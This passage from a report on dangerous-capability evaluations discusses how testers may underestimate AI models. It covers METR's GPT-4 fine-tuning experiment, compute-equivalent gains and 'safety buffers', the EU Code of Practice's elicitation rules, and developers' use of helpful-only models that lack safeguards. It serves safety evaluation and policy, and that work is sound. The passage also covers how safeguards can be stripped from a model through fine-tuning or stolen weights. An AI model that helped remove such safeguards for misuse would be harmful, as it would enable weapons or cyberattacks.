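METR took this as tentative evidence that a model is hard to improve dramatically once it has had competent training for this kind of work. But the gain could still be large even though it was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the errors were independent, the true gain could be anything from about zero to 16 points, so a safety margin of 8 points might be too small.

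The experiment could be misleading in either direction. METR chose tasks whose difficulty suited these models, which may have exaggerated the differences between them. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. The results also come from a 2023 model, so evaluators can't use them to set a margin for a current one.

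Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such improvements in terms of training compute. They ask how much more compute a developer would have needed to get the same gain by training a larger model:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned through fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The researchers estimate that training GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

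Most of the improvements studied in the paper raised performance more than using 5 times the training compute would have, and some raised it more than using 20 times. Fine-tuning a model for them typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. For GPT-4, which the paper estimates cost $50 million in compute to train, that would be under $500,000, so far more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

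Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which a developer introduces protections before its models reach the level the developer considers dangerous. For example, if a developer expects its models to become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and later improvements could be worth a 5-fold increase in training compute, it should introduce protections at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the improvements could be worth a 20-fold increase, it should do so at 5 × 10²⁴.

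The factor is hard to choose. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also vary greatly between tasks. OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but brought no gain on many other language benchmarks. A factor averaged over ordinary benchmarks could therefore be far too low for a particular dangerous task. It is also unclear how large the total gain is when several improvements are combined.

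### Current rules and practice

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

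The code's safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, applies to the most advanced models. It includes these commitments on elicitation:

- Developers use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model. The text gives fine-tuning as an example, along with prompts, tools and scaffolds.
- Their elicitation at least matches what the relevant misusers could do.
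- Their safety margin allows for the possibility that the tests underestimated the model.
- They report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model.
- Testers get adequate access, including to a helpful-only version where appropriate, and enough time. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

The code doesn't require fine-tuning in every test, but without fine-tuning, a developer that publishes its model's weights would find it hard to match what misusers could do. The code's glossary also defines "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer can't rely only on its public product's refusals (European Commission).

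Testers may not reach a conclusion if they have too little time. METR apparently had about ten days to test OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, and could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities. When the time ran out, many of the model's failures still looked fixable.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had disclosed by November 2025:

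| Developer and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Helpful-only versions in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; also tools, scaffolds and revised prompts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Custom training, including helpful-only versions, but without stating for which tests; also tools and repeated attempts |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, prompt design and repeated attempts |
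| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

The last five may have done more than they disclosed. But a low score is weak evidence of safety when the developer doesn't describe its elicitation, particularly if people can download the model, as they can with DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4.

Anthropic still uses helpful-only models, such as the version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that it tested in 2026 on running online influence campaigns. Anthropic says only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. A low biology score for Fable 5 would therefore show little about what those partners, or someone who stole the weights, could do.

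In some of its tests of Astra, OpenAI dealt with refusals another way, by counting them as successes to get a conservative upper bound. This requires no training, but it can't correct for a poor scaffold or for skills that fine-tuning might have improved.

The leading developers can now use low scores less often to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make chemical or biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High in the Preparedness Framework. A model can qualify by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and developing working attacks on them without human help (OpenAI).

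In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold, about 13 months after releasing gpt-oss as a model below High. Stronger elicitation could not reverse that conclusion, because it can only reveal more ability. OpenAI instead based its case for releasing Astra largely on protections such as training against misuse, monitoring the model's tool use, and tighter security for the weights.
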